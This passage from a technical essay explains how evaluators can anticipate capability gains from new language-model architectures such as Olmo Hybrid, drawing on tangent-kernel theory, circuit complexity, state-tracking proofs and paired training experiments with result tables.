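Testing every combination of components would show which ones produce a gain together, but the number of tests grows quickly. For ten components, testing them one at a time takes 11 runs including the baseline, testing every pair as well takes 56, and testing every combination takes 1,024. Even the 56 runs could miss a gain that needs three components together. Researchers have also measured interactions between improvements to language models, so the problem is not limited to toy examples. Evaluators can choose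 which combinations to test by working out what each component can compute. For example, a task that requires tracking a changing position and then fetching the item stored there may need both recurrence and attention.

### Linearizing a network around its starting weights

A more sophisticated linear analysis keeps the hidden layer and its nonlinear functions, but assumes that training moves the weights only slightly. Write θ for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. For weights near the start, calculus gives

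$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The last factor is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how fast the output for input x changes as that weight changes. The slopes are calculated at the start and then stay fixed, so they act as features of the input, and training becomes a linear regression on them. These features can be complicated functions of x, so the approximation can represent much more than a weighted sum of the raw inputs.

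The neural tangent kernel, named in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures how similar two inputs are. To compute it, take the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight, multiply the two inputs' slopes for that weight, and add the products across all weights. A kernel method makes predictions from such similarities, and the similarity measure does not change during training.

The two-weight network above shows that the linear approximation is accurate for small weight changes but not for large ones. Suppose both weights are 0.1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 0.01. If each weight rises by 0.01, the true output is 0.0121 and the approximation gives 0.012. If each rises by 0.9, the true output is 1, but the approximation gives 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19. The missing 0.81 is the product of the two changes, an interaction like x₁x₂ in XOR.

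The linear approximation is accurate when the weights barely change during training, which happens in some very wide networks with suitable starting weights and step sizes. Training such a network resembles training Rosenblatt's perceptron with fixed association units, because both adjust how much each feature counts without creating new features. In practice, evaluators need to know how much a network gains when training can also change its features.

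### Trained and fixed features on parity

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that the gain can be exponential. Their theorem covers every method that fits a weighted sum to N fixed features, each between −1 and 1, with a weight vector of length at most B. For parities of k out of n bits, with k no more than n/16, at least one choice of relevant bits gives

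$$\text{loss}\ \ge\ \frac12-\frac{\sqrt N\,B}{\sqrt2\cdot 2^k}$$

The loss is the hinge loss, which is 1 for a method that always outputs zero and 0 for one that is confidently right every time. If B is 100, lowering this bound to 0.1 takes about 140 million features for a 21-bit parity and 1.5 × 10²⁰ for a 41-bit one. The bound also applies to tangent kernels, because their features are fixed before training.

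Daniely and Malach also proved that gradient descent can learn the same task on a network with one hidden layer whose size grows only as a power of k. The proof relies on unusual inputs, in which the bits are random in half the examples but the relevant bits are all equal in the other half. Since k is odd, each relevant bit matches the answer in the second half, and the first training step uses that correlation to pick out the relevant bits. The output weights can then combine the resulting features into parity.

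The theorem is a weak guide to networks of practical size because it also requires k to be at most a constant times the tenth root of n. If that constant were 1, the theorem would apply to a 7-bit parity only when the input had at least 282 million bits.

Their experiment used ordinary images instead. The task was to tell whether the sum of a strip of handwritten digits was odd or even. They compared a network with 512 hidden units to a version held to its linear approximation and to two models with 512 random, fixed features. With one digit, all four performed about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear models did barely better than chance. Fixed-feature models with many more than 512 features might do better, but the one-digit test would have been a misleading forecast of how these models compared on three digits.

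In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked whether a kernel method must have at least some "edge", meaning an improvement over always predicting zero, on a task that a network can learn. In one of their tasks, most examples have random bits, but a fraction α have bits that are more likely to be 1. For a 7-bit parity, each relevant bit then has a correlation of α/64 with the answer, while each irrelevant bit has a correlation of only α/256. Gradient descent can amplify this tiny difference.

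They trained a network with 128 hidden units on such a parity with 128 input bits, and it succeeded when some examples had the lean. There are about 95 billion ways to choose the 7 relevant bits from 128, and the network has only about 16,600 weights. By their theorem, for at least one choice of relevant bits, no kernel with about 16,600 features can reduce the squared loss to more than about α/2 below 0.5. A small lean therefore lets the network learn the task but leaves the kernel close to useless.

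Malach and colleagues also showed that if a network outputs zero for every input at the start and gradient descent succeeds, the tangent kernel must have an edge, which provides some warning of the gain. Training can begin only if the initial slope of the loss is large enough to detect, and the linear approximation has the same slope near the start. But the guaranteed edge can be tiny. If gradient descent works with slopes accurate to 1% of the model's scale, the guarantee is only 0.00005 on a loss of 0.5. For a network that starts with nonzero outputs, they constructed a task where the tangent kernel has no edge at all and gradient descent still succeeds.

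Trained features can also reduce the data needed for tasks that both methods can learn. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied an XOR-like task in which two of d inputs determine the answer and the rest are noise. The tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples, while the best network with a penalty on large weights needs on the order of d. With 1,000 inputs, the difference is roughly a thousandfold, ignoring constants. This result assumes the best possible weights, and the proof that training finds them covers only infinitely wide networks. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) comes closer to practice by proving that training with large steps learns XOR data from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. In its experiments, 20 hidden units were enough, but these units square their inputs, so products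 such as x₁x₂ are built in.

A neural network does not always succeed where a linear method fails. A hidden layer of n units can represent the parity of n bits, but Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a standard form of gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a minimum size. The intuition, described in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), is that on random inputs the slope of the loss is almost the same whichever parity is the target, so it barely guides training.

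Small sparse parities are easier to learn. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of at most 30, with balanced random inputs. For every combination of settings, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. In most of these networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly. They also proved that an idealized network's error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time before it succeeds. An evaluator who extrapolated this error in a straight line would forecast failure until just before the network learned the task.

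### When a linear forecast works

Regression is still worth using despite the failure on XOR. It has to be linear in its weights but not in the original inputs, so it can include the product x₁x₂ and solve XOR exactly. Kernels can improve in the same way. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) found that parity is the hardest function to learn for many network kernels, but that choosing the network's nonlinear function to suit the problem greatly improved the results.

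The hard part is knowing which interaction term to include. Fifty inputs have 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. An analyst who tries them all on limited data will find many that seem to matter by chance, so it's much better to have a reason to expect a particular interaction, usually from understanding how the system works. A regression that includes the right interaction then partly reflects what the analyst already knew.

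For language models, log loss against log compute is also often close to a straight line, and the scaling law fitted to small transformers was off by only 0.28% for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. The fit can be this close even if the parts of a transformer interact, because every model used in the fit had those parts, including attention and nonlinear layers, so the data already included the effects of combining them. A new component can add an interaction that none of those models had.

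Even an accurate loss forecast can miss a new ability. Suppose an architectural change raises the probability a model gives the right token from one half to nearly one, but only for one token in a thousand. The average loss falls by 0.001 × 0.69, or about 0.0007. For a model with a loss of 2.1, that is a 0.03% change, far too small to detect when the forecast error is 0.28%. But if those tokens are the answers to one kind of problem, the model may go from guessing to solving it.

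Evaluators can trust a linear forecast if the models behind it already combine the new component with the parts it will work with, and if the forecast has correctly predicted the same measure on a larger model left out of the fit. If no such models exist, evaluators need to train small ones with the combination before assuming that the gains add. A flat line at chance level is not evidence that an ability will stay absent.

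## Working out what the new architecture can represent

An evaluator can learn something about a new architecture before anyone trains it, by comparing what it and its predecessor could compute with the best possible weights, as with XOR and the hidden layer. For a language model, the comparison takes four steps:

1. Name the operation that changed, as exactly as its published formula allows.
2. Find problems that the old architecture provably cannot solve.
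3. Check whether the new architecture can solve them, ideally by writing down weights that do.
4. Check whether those problems occur in real tasks, at lengths where the limit applies.

Olmo Hybrid is a good worked example because its developers published an exact formula and a set of proofs. Many of the proofs compare neural networks to Boolean circuits.

### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

A Boolean circuit computes a yes-or-no answer from a string of bits by passing them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, a NOT gate reverses its input, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit takes inputs of only one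 length, so theorists ask how the number of gates and the depth must grow with the input length n.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates may grow as a power of n and each gate, including majority gates, may have any number of inputs. In NC1, the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, but each gate has at most two inputs. Parity is in TC0 because the network of n threshold units described earlier computes it at constant depth. It is also in NC1 because a circuit of two-input gates can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits.

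Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The standard conjecture is that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate text behaves like a shallow circuit. In each layer, every position simultaneously scores the other positions it can attend to, takes a weighted average of what they contain, and applies a small network to the result. If each number has about log n bits, where n is the length of the text, a constant-depth circuit can carry out each of these operations, with majority gates needed for the averaging. Stacking one such circuit per layer gives a circuit for the whole model. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the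 circuit's depth doesn't either, and everything the model can compute lies in TC0.

What the model can represent depends on the precision assumed. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a constant number of bits, attention cannot spread evenly over a long input, and the model falls into a weaker class without majority gates. With unlimited precision it could represent much more, but no real computer has that.

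### Tracking swaps of five objects

Suppose there are five cups in a row with a different object under each, and someone reads out a long list of swaps, then asks which object is under the first cup. The task needs little memory, since there are only 120 possible arrangements and seven bits can record the current one. It is difficult because the order of the swaps matters, and attention averages over tokens, with no direct way to apply the 57th swap to the result of the first 56. A model could apply one swap per layer, but it would then need more layers for longer lists.

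In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that a simple translation turns any NC1 problem into a sequence of swaps of five objects, so tracking such swaps is as hard as any problem in NC1. Unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class, then, no fixed-depth transformer can track them at every length, whatever its weights.

The number five matters because the task has a shortcut with fewer objects. With two objects, only the number of swaps matters, so the task is parity, and a shallow circuit can count the swaps in any order. With three or four objects, the task breaks down into a few layers of similar counting problems. With five, it does not break down this way.

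*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proved that S4 and Mamba, two early linear RNNs, are also confined to TC0, even though they update a memory at every token. Evaluators therefore need to identify the exact operation an architecture uses, because knowing only that it is recurrent isn't enough to support a forecast.

Older recurrent networks can track the swaps because they apply a nonlinear function to their memory at every token. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this function also forces a computer to process the tokens one at a time, which makes training slow. A linear update avoids this. If three tokens multiply the memory by matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃, the computer can work out A₃A₂ before it knows what the memory contains, so it can process different stretches of text in parallel.

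Merrill and colleagues show that, under another standard conjecture, an architecture that could solve every polynomial-time problem could not process long texts efficiently in parallel. Any model that trains in parallel will therefore be unable to solve some problems, though it could still solve more than a transformer can. If a developer accepts slower training, even in a single layer as Mishra and colleagues do in some of their models, the evaluator should repeat the comparison.

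### How a factor of two adds an ability

A linear RNN layer updates its memory H by the rule

$$H_t=A_tH_{t-1}+B_t$$

The current token determines both the matrix A, which transforms the old memory, and B, which adds new content. What the layer can compute depends mainly on which matrices A the architecture allows. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the memory separately and cannot exchange two of them. In DeltaNet, the predecessor of the Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid,

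$$A=I-\beta kk^{\top}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The vector k has length 1 and acts as an address in the memory, kkᵀ is the table of products of its entries, and β is a number between 0 and 1. When β is 1, multiplying by the whole matrix erases whatever the memory holds at address k, which makes room for a new value.

Take k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1. The original rule and the version with the factor of two then give

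$$I-kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the memory holds 3 and 7, the matrix on the left replaces both with their average, 5. That loses information, because 4 and 6 would have given the same result. The matrix on the right swaps the two items, giving 7 and 3.

The two matrices differ in their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Both matrices leave (1, 1) unchanged, so both have the eigenvalue 1. But I − kkᵀ multiplies (1, −1) by 0, which erases the difference between the two items, while I − 2kkᵀ multiplies it by −1, which reverses that difference.

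*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that a linear RNN with finite precision cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even) at every length if all its eigenvalues are zero or positive, however many layers it has. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It uses an input of only 1s, for which the correct answer alternates between odd and even at each token. With nonnegative eigenvalues, the state either settles towards a fixed value or keeps growing in one direction, and after enough tokens rounding makes successive states identical. With a negative eigenvalue, the RNN can compute parity by storing a single number h, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 − h whenever the input is 1.

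The factor of two requires no extra computation, but a DeltaNet layer can still make only one swap per token, and rearranging all five objects can take four. A model that receives the whole rearrangement as one token would then need to multiply four swap matrices together. This limit matters less in ordinary text, which often spreads an update over several tokens. A single layer also cannot count in threes, because that requires a rotation and each of its matrices has only real eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues showed that two layers together can count this way.

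The swap is also only approximate in practice, because β is always slightly below 1 in Olmo Hybrid's formula. If β were 0.999, each swap would keep 99.8% of the difference between the two items, and 128 swaps of the same pair would leave about 77%. A second learned factor also makes the whole memory fade slightly.

According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet without the factor of two, so their recurrent layers don't have the same abilities as Olmo Hybrid's. An evaluator who knew only that all four models mix attention with Gated DeltaNet could easily miss this difference.

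### Why a fixed memory limits recall

Suppose a network reads a list of m bits and only then learns which one it has to report. If its memory has B bits and B is less than m, there are more possible lists than memory states, so at least two lists must leave the memory in the same state. If the network is asked about a position where those two lists differ, it gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one. No training method can prevent this. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to make the same point, that a prediction cannot contain more information about the earlier text than the memory does.

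This bound is loose for a layer of realistic size. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads (units that work in parallel), and each head's memory is a table of 96 by 192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the layer's memory totals 8.8 million bits. A text of 32,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most about 540,000 bits, so one layer could in principle store it all.

The layer's lookup method is more restrictive. A head stores a value v at address k by adding the matrix vkᵀ to its memory. To retrieve a value, it multiplies the memory by a query q, which returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its address matches q. Retrieval is exact only if the other addresses are perpendicular to the query, and in 96 dimensions at most 96 addresses can be mutually perpendicular. Beyond that, the stored items start to interfere. Mishra and colleagues report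 that this overloading shows up as weak performance on tests that require finding specific information in a long text.

Attention does not have this problem because it keeps a separate address and value for every token.

### A problem that needs both abilities

Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid model can solve a problem they call state-based recall, which neither kind of layer can solve alone. The input is a list of bits, five variables that each contain a position in the list, and a sequence of swaps between the variables. The model must report the bit at the position that the first variable contains after the swaps.

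For example, suppose the list is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the variables a to e contain 4, 1, 3, 2 and 5. If we swap a with c and then c with e, the variable a contains 3, so the answer is the third bit, which is 1. Computer programs do this whenever they rearrange variables and then use one to look something up.

A hybrid can solve the problem in two ways. If the recurrent layers come first, they carry out the swaps on the positions, and attention then fetches the bit at the final position. If attention comes first, it replaces each position with the bit stored there, which gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 in the example, and the recurrent layers then swap the bits. Either way, *a* comes out as 1, so one change between recurrence and attention, in either order, is enough. Nobody knows whether alternating more often lets a hybrid represent anything more.

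If the list is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the variables are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the answer is 1 exactly when the first object is back in its original place. A model that got this right for every sequence of swaps could solve any NC1 problem, so a transformer alone fails if TC0 and NC1 differ, as is conjectured. If the swaps cancel each other out, the task is plain recall. An RNN alone fails at this because the list comes before the variables, so the network would have to store the whole list. This limit on RNNs does not depend on the conjecture.

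Evaluators who test the two architectures separately can miss this gain too, because a pure transformer and a pure linear RNN could both score near chance on long versions of the problem.

Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general result about models that receive blank padding tokens after the input, which contain no information but give the model extra positions in which to compute. With enough padding, a fixed-depth transformer can solve every problem in TC0 and nothing else, whereas a padded hybrid can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's theorem to show that attention layers can translate the problem into a sequence of swaps of five objects, which recurrent layers then carry out. A padded hybrid can therefore evaluate logical formulas of any length, such as "(true and false) or true", which a padded transformer cannot do if TC0 and NC1 differ.

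The theorem allows padding to grow as any fixed power of the input length. If it grew as the square, an input of 1,000 tokens would need a million padding tokens. The theorem therefore describes what the combination of layers makes possible, but it is a poor guide to what a deployed model does in one pass. It is still unknown whether a hybrid can evaluate formulas without padding.

Padding also helps evaluators spot changes that don't expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that making a padded transformer wider, or switching between two common mathematical models of attention, did not change the class of problems it could solve, provided each position could store enough bits to identify that position. Depth did affect this class, as did whether numerical precision grew with the input. If a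 developer announces wider layers, an evaluator may reasonably expect better efficiency, but this theory gives no reason to expect a new kind of ability.

### What a second attention layer adds

Limits on shallow networks are easier to prove than limits on deep ones. The best-known example is the induction task, in which a model must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the model should predict "Lovelace". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that one attention layer needs a size proportional to the length of the input, while two layers need a size proportional only to its logarithm. Size means the number of heads, times the number of values representing each token, times the bits per value.

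The proof treats the attention layer as a message from Alice, who knows k bits, to Bob, who wants to learn one of them without telling her which. In the input, Alice's bits alternate with markers that Bob chooses, and he puts a question mark just before the bit he wants. The input ends with another question mark, so a model that solves the induction task will output that bit.

In a single attention layer, the final output depends on a weighted average over all the tokens. Each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can add up the contributions of her own bits without knowing where Bob's marker is. She sends Bob the totals, and he adds the contributions of his markers to get the answer. The length of her message is roughly the size of the layer. Bob can recover whichever bit he wants only if the message has at least k bits, so the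 layer's size must be at least roughly k.

A second layer avoids the problem. The first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. The second layer can then use that record to find a token that follows a question mark, and copy it.

Other papers use similar arguments for related tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that a small single layer cannot recognize correctly nested brackets, and *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that such a layer cannot reliably chain two lookups, such as finding a person's employer and then the employer's address. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a layer must grow with the number of connections in a graph to find the one node that a given node points to. The number of heads can also matter. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) describes a task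 that two narrow heads can solve but one head cannot, however wide.

The message argument stops working at two layers. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that a small two-layer transformer can check whether the two halves of its input match, which Alice and Bob can't do with a short message. Many proofs of limits on deeper transformers therefore rely on conjectures. For example, chaining k induction steps seems to require a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of k, but Sanford and colleagues note that the proof assumes a conjecture about parallel computing.

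Current language models already have dozens of layers, so no one should now expect a gain from going from one layer to two. The difference still matters when a new design removes attention layers. A hybrid with a single attention layer could still solve the induction task if an earlier recurrent layer recorded the preceding token, but a design with no such substitute might lose the ability. Depth also matters for looped transformers, which increase their effective depth by reusing the same layers.

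### From theorems to real tasks

All of these limits concern inputs of unlimited length, and they can be very loose at the lengths people use. Consider a single attention layer with 32 heads, 4,096 values per token and 16 bits per value. Sanford and colleagues measure a layer's size as the product of these three numbers, which here is about 2.1 million. Even if the unknown constant in their proof were 1, the theorem would rule out the induction task only for inputs longer than about 4.2 million tokens. Yet they cite an experiment in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not, so the practical difference appeared at much shorter lengths than the theorem covers.

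The limit on tracking swaps is similar. A model could memorize the answers for short sequences, but the number of sequences grows too quickly for this to work on longer ones. Five objects allow ten possible swaps, so there are 10,000 sequences of four swaps and 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. A better method is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as in the circuit for parity. That takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the maximum length can solve any task of this type up to that length. A model with a few dozen layers might therefore have enough depth for any sequence of swaps it is likely to be given.

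They also warn that transformers are hard to train on such tasks, so their theorem overestimates what real models learn. The theory is most useful for choosing what to test. The old architecture needs an elaborate method that uses more layers as the list grows, while the new one can repeat the same simple step. An evaluator should therefore expect the gap between them to widen with the number of updates, and should test lists of several lengths.

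The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is unproved. If they turned out to be equal, some fixed-depth transformer could track the swaps at every length, but the proof might require an enormous network, and today's models would be no better at the task. The idealized assumptions about precision are a bigger worry because they can suggest the wrong remedy. Earlier theorems implied that more bits per number would help with long chains of reasoning. But when Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers on Sudoku puzzles, going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, while making the model larger clearly helped.

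Chain of thought is a much stronger reason to doubt a large gain. A transformer can track the cups by writing down the arrangement after every swap. A fixed-depth model can easily produce each new line because it depends only on the previous line and the next swap. A thousand swaps would take about 5,000 tokens if each arrangement took five.

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of intermediate tokens it writes. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays within TC0. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can compute any function that takes linear time. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve every polynomial-time problem. The last two results assume idealized attention that uses only the best matches.

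Earlier constructions could take about 100 million tokens to run a program with 10,000 steps, because they imitated a machine that has to move step by step along a tape to reach its data. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct method. For a program of the same length without multiplication or division, it would need something like 130,000 tokens, ignoring constants. A hybrid with a single linear RNN layer can also run such programs efficiently, and its width does not need to grow with the length of the program.

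Long reasoning eventually fills the model's context, but the harness can help. Brösamle and Eckstein showed that if a model can periodically replace its notes with a summary, the context it needs depends on how much memory the task takes, not the number of steps. Tools also help, since a model that can run code doesn't have to track the variables itself.

If a model already writes out its reasoning, better state tracking should mostly reduce the number of tokens it needs. The new architecture could still make a large difference when the model has to answer immediately, when it has a small token budget, or when a single written step contains many hidden updates. An evaluator should compare the new model with the old model's best performance using reasoning and tools, then repeat the test without them to see whether the underlying ability has changed. The second test also matters for oversight,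 because a hybrid might do in its memory what a transformer would have to write down where people could read it.

The last step is to check whether real tasks contain these problems. Code is the clearest case, since running a program in one's head requires both tracking variables and looking up values. Following a chess game in certain notations also involves these problems, as does, in principle, keeping track of people and objects in a story. It is much less clear how often ordinary text requires long sequences of updates. Chen and colleagues list this as an open question for their theory, and the factor of two made little difference to how well smaller models related to Olmo Hybrid learned to predict ordinary text. Evaluators could reasonably expect gains first in tasks that resemble running a program without writing down the steps, and be much less confident about gains on general benchmarks.

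| Change | Problems it adds | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer to two | The induction task with a small network | Tracking swaps of five objects, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Wider layers in a padded transformer | None | Tracking swaps of five objects, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Negative eigenvalues in a diagonal linear RNN such as Mamba | Parity | Counting in threes; recall beyond its memory; tracking swaps of five objects, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
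| Negative eigenvalues in DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet | Parity; tracking swaps of five objects, one per token | Recall beyond its memory |
| Transformer to a hybrid with negative eigenvalues | Tracking swaps of five objects; state-based recall | Some problems that need a long series of steps, under standard conjectures |
| Padding tokens added to that hybrid | Every problem in NC1, including evaluating logical formulas | Some problems that need a long series of steps, under standard conjectures |
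| Chain of thought added to a transformer | Every polynomial-time problem, if the model can write enough | Tracking long lists of swaps when it must answer at once, if TC0 and NC1 differ |

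## Testing whether training finds the new ability

More than twenty years passed between the proof that suitable weights exist for networks with hidden layers and a practical way to find them. Evaluators can now check much sooner whether training finds such weights by running a paired test on small modern networks. They train two models that differ in one component and compare them on the same task.

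### Designing a paired test

The task is usually synthetic, meaning that a program generates the examples, so the evaluator knows every correct answer, never runs out of examples, and can raise the difficulty by changing one number, such as how many swaps the model has to follow. For example, the evaluator might train both models on sequences of up to 64 swaps, then test them on sequences of 128. A model that learned to apply one swap at a time should still succeed on the longer sequences, while one that memorized common patterns, or learned a method that works only up to a certain length, will usually fail.

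If only the new model succeeds, the evaluator removes the component thought to be responsible, retrains, and repeats the test. A control task that shouldn't need the component also helps. If the retrained model does worse on that task too, the removal probably damaged the network more generally.

It is hard to make two models differ in only one component. Older nonlinear RNNs predict text worse than linear ones, but Mishra and colleagues concluded that most of the gap came from the older networks' smaller memories. When they gave a nonlinear RNN a larger memory and combined it with attention, it predicted text better than an equivalent hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. An evaluator who compared the older designs without matching their memories would have wrongly blamed the nonlinear function.

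### The Olmo Hybrid experiments

Merrill and colleagues ran paired tests on the three problems from their theory: state tracking, recall, and state-based recall, which combines the two. They trained a transformer, a linear RNN made of Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. They also trained versions of the linear RNN and the hybrid that omit the factor of two in the update rule and so have no negative eigenvalues. Every model had four layers and represented each token with 256 numbers.

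Each example was a short program that ended by checking a value, and the model had to supply that value. For state tracking, it was the value of one of five variables that the program had updated many times. For recall and state-based recall, it was a bit from a list. The state tracking and state-based recall models trained on lengths from 8 to 64, so a test at 128 was beyond their training range. The recall models trained on 128 bits from the start, so their results don't show whether recall extends to longer lists.

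| Model | State tracking, 128 updates | Recall, 128 bits | State-based recall, 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
| Linear RNN | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Linear RNN without negative eigenvalues | 22% | 67% | 57% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |
| Random guessing | about 20% | 50% | 50% |

Each score comes from 256 new examples, so a score of 57% could be off by about six points either way, and a perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate of about 1%. The main differences between scores are much larger than these margins.

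Recall is a useful control. Removing negative eigenvalues from the linear RNN ruined its state tracking but barely changed its recall, so the removal did not make the network worse at everything.

Models trained on state-based recall show the kind of interaction that testing one change at a time misses. The linear RNN without negative eigenvalues scored 57%. Adding negative eigenvalues alone raised the score to 64%, and replacing the last layer with attention alone left it at 57%. Adding up these separate effects gives a forecast of less than 65% for a model with both changes, but that model scored 100%.

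The transformer scored only 51% on state tracking with four updates and 28% with eight. The theorems don't explain failures at such short lengths, since a network could combine eight updates in pairs in three rounds, and this one had four layers. Training probably failed to find a solution that existed. A transformer with better training might do much better on short sequences, so the gap between the two architectures at those lengths is weak evidence about what each can represent.

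For each architecture, all of these scores also come from the run that did best at the hardest level. For state tracking and recall, Merrill and colleagues tried ten combinations of learning rate (the size of the training steps) and schedule (how that size changes over time). For state-based recall, they tried four combinations with five random seeds each, where a seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. Reporting the best run shows whether training can find the ability, but not how often it does, which a developer who trains one large model needs to know. If only one run in ten succeeds on average, at least one of ten runs will still succeed 65% of the time.

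Chen and colleagues tested reliability more directly, using small models and success criteria fixed before they collected any data. On a task that combined retrieval with state tracking, the hybrid succeeded with every seed. No other type of model met the criterion, though one purely recurrent network also solved the task. They concluded that the models differed in how reliably they trained, and that the experiment did not show that a recurrent network of that size cannot solve the task. A difference in reliability still matters in practice, but it gives less reason than an inability would to expect the old architecture to keep failing, because better training could close the gap.

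### Extra help in the training data

The programs in the state-tracking and state-based recall experiments also contained intermediate checks. A line such as "assert b == 3" in the middle of a program reveals part of the current state, and the model learns from predicting the 3. In state-based recall, 80% of the training examples had such checks. Ordinary text may reveal the state much less often.

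Merrill and colleagues took this method from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much it matters. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained transformer, on programs with 64 commands that rearranged five variables. The programs printed part of the state after every command or only after every few. When each command was a single swap, accuracy fell rapidly as the gap between printed values grew from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model did not learn the task.

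Siems and colleagues then trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, one with negative eigenvalues and one without, from scratch. Each model had 280 million weights. The training programs had up to 64 commands and printed part of the state at least once every eight commands. The test programs had 128 commands and printed part of the state every sixteen commands. Only DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the state reliably, which it did with all five seeds.

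They also traced the ability to one head in layer 12, which used an eigenvalue close to −1 for most tokens, as a swap requires. They restricted each head in that layer in turn to positive eigenvalues, without retraining, and accuracy fell only when they restricted this one. Merrill and colleagues instead retrained their models without negative eigenvalues. Restricting a trained model shows which part it relies on, but a model retrained under the same restriction might find another solution, so evaluators learn more from doing both.

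Real programs are also harder to track because some updates are hidden. A program might swap two variables depending on a random number or on data from another computer, so the model has to track the probability of each possible state. Suppose two variables swap with probability 0.5 and the program then prints one of them. The printed value rules out one order, so the model should divide the other order's probability, 0.5, by itself to get 1. A linear update cannot do that division, so after twenty such swaps and prints, a number that should be 1 has shrunk to less than a millionth. Siems and colleagues conclude that linear RNNs can be worse than nonlinear ones at this kind of tracking.

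They also note that better results on synthetic tests have brought only modest gains in evaluations of language models. Success with frequent checks shows that training can find an ability when the data make it easy to find. Before forecasting the same gain for a large model, evaluators should repeat the test with some updates hidden and with checks as rare as they are in the real training data.

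### When the network could already represent the answer

Some architectural changes help mainly by making it easier for a network to learn functions it could already represent. The best-known example is the skip connection, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used to train very deep networks. The paper compared 18-layer and 34-layer networks with and without skip connections on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In the plain networks, each layer passed its output only to the next layer. The table gives the share of validation images for which each network's top answer was wrong.

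| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With skip connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

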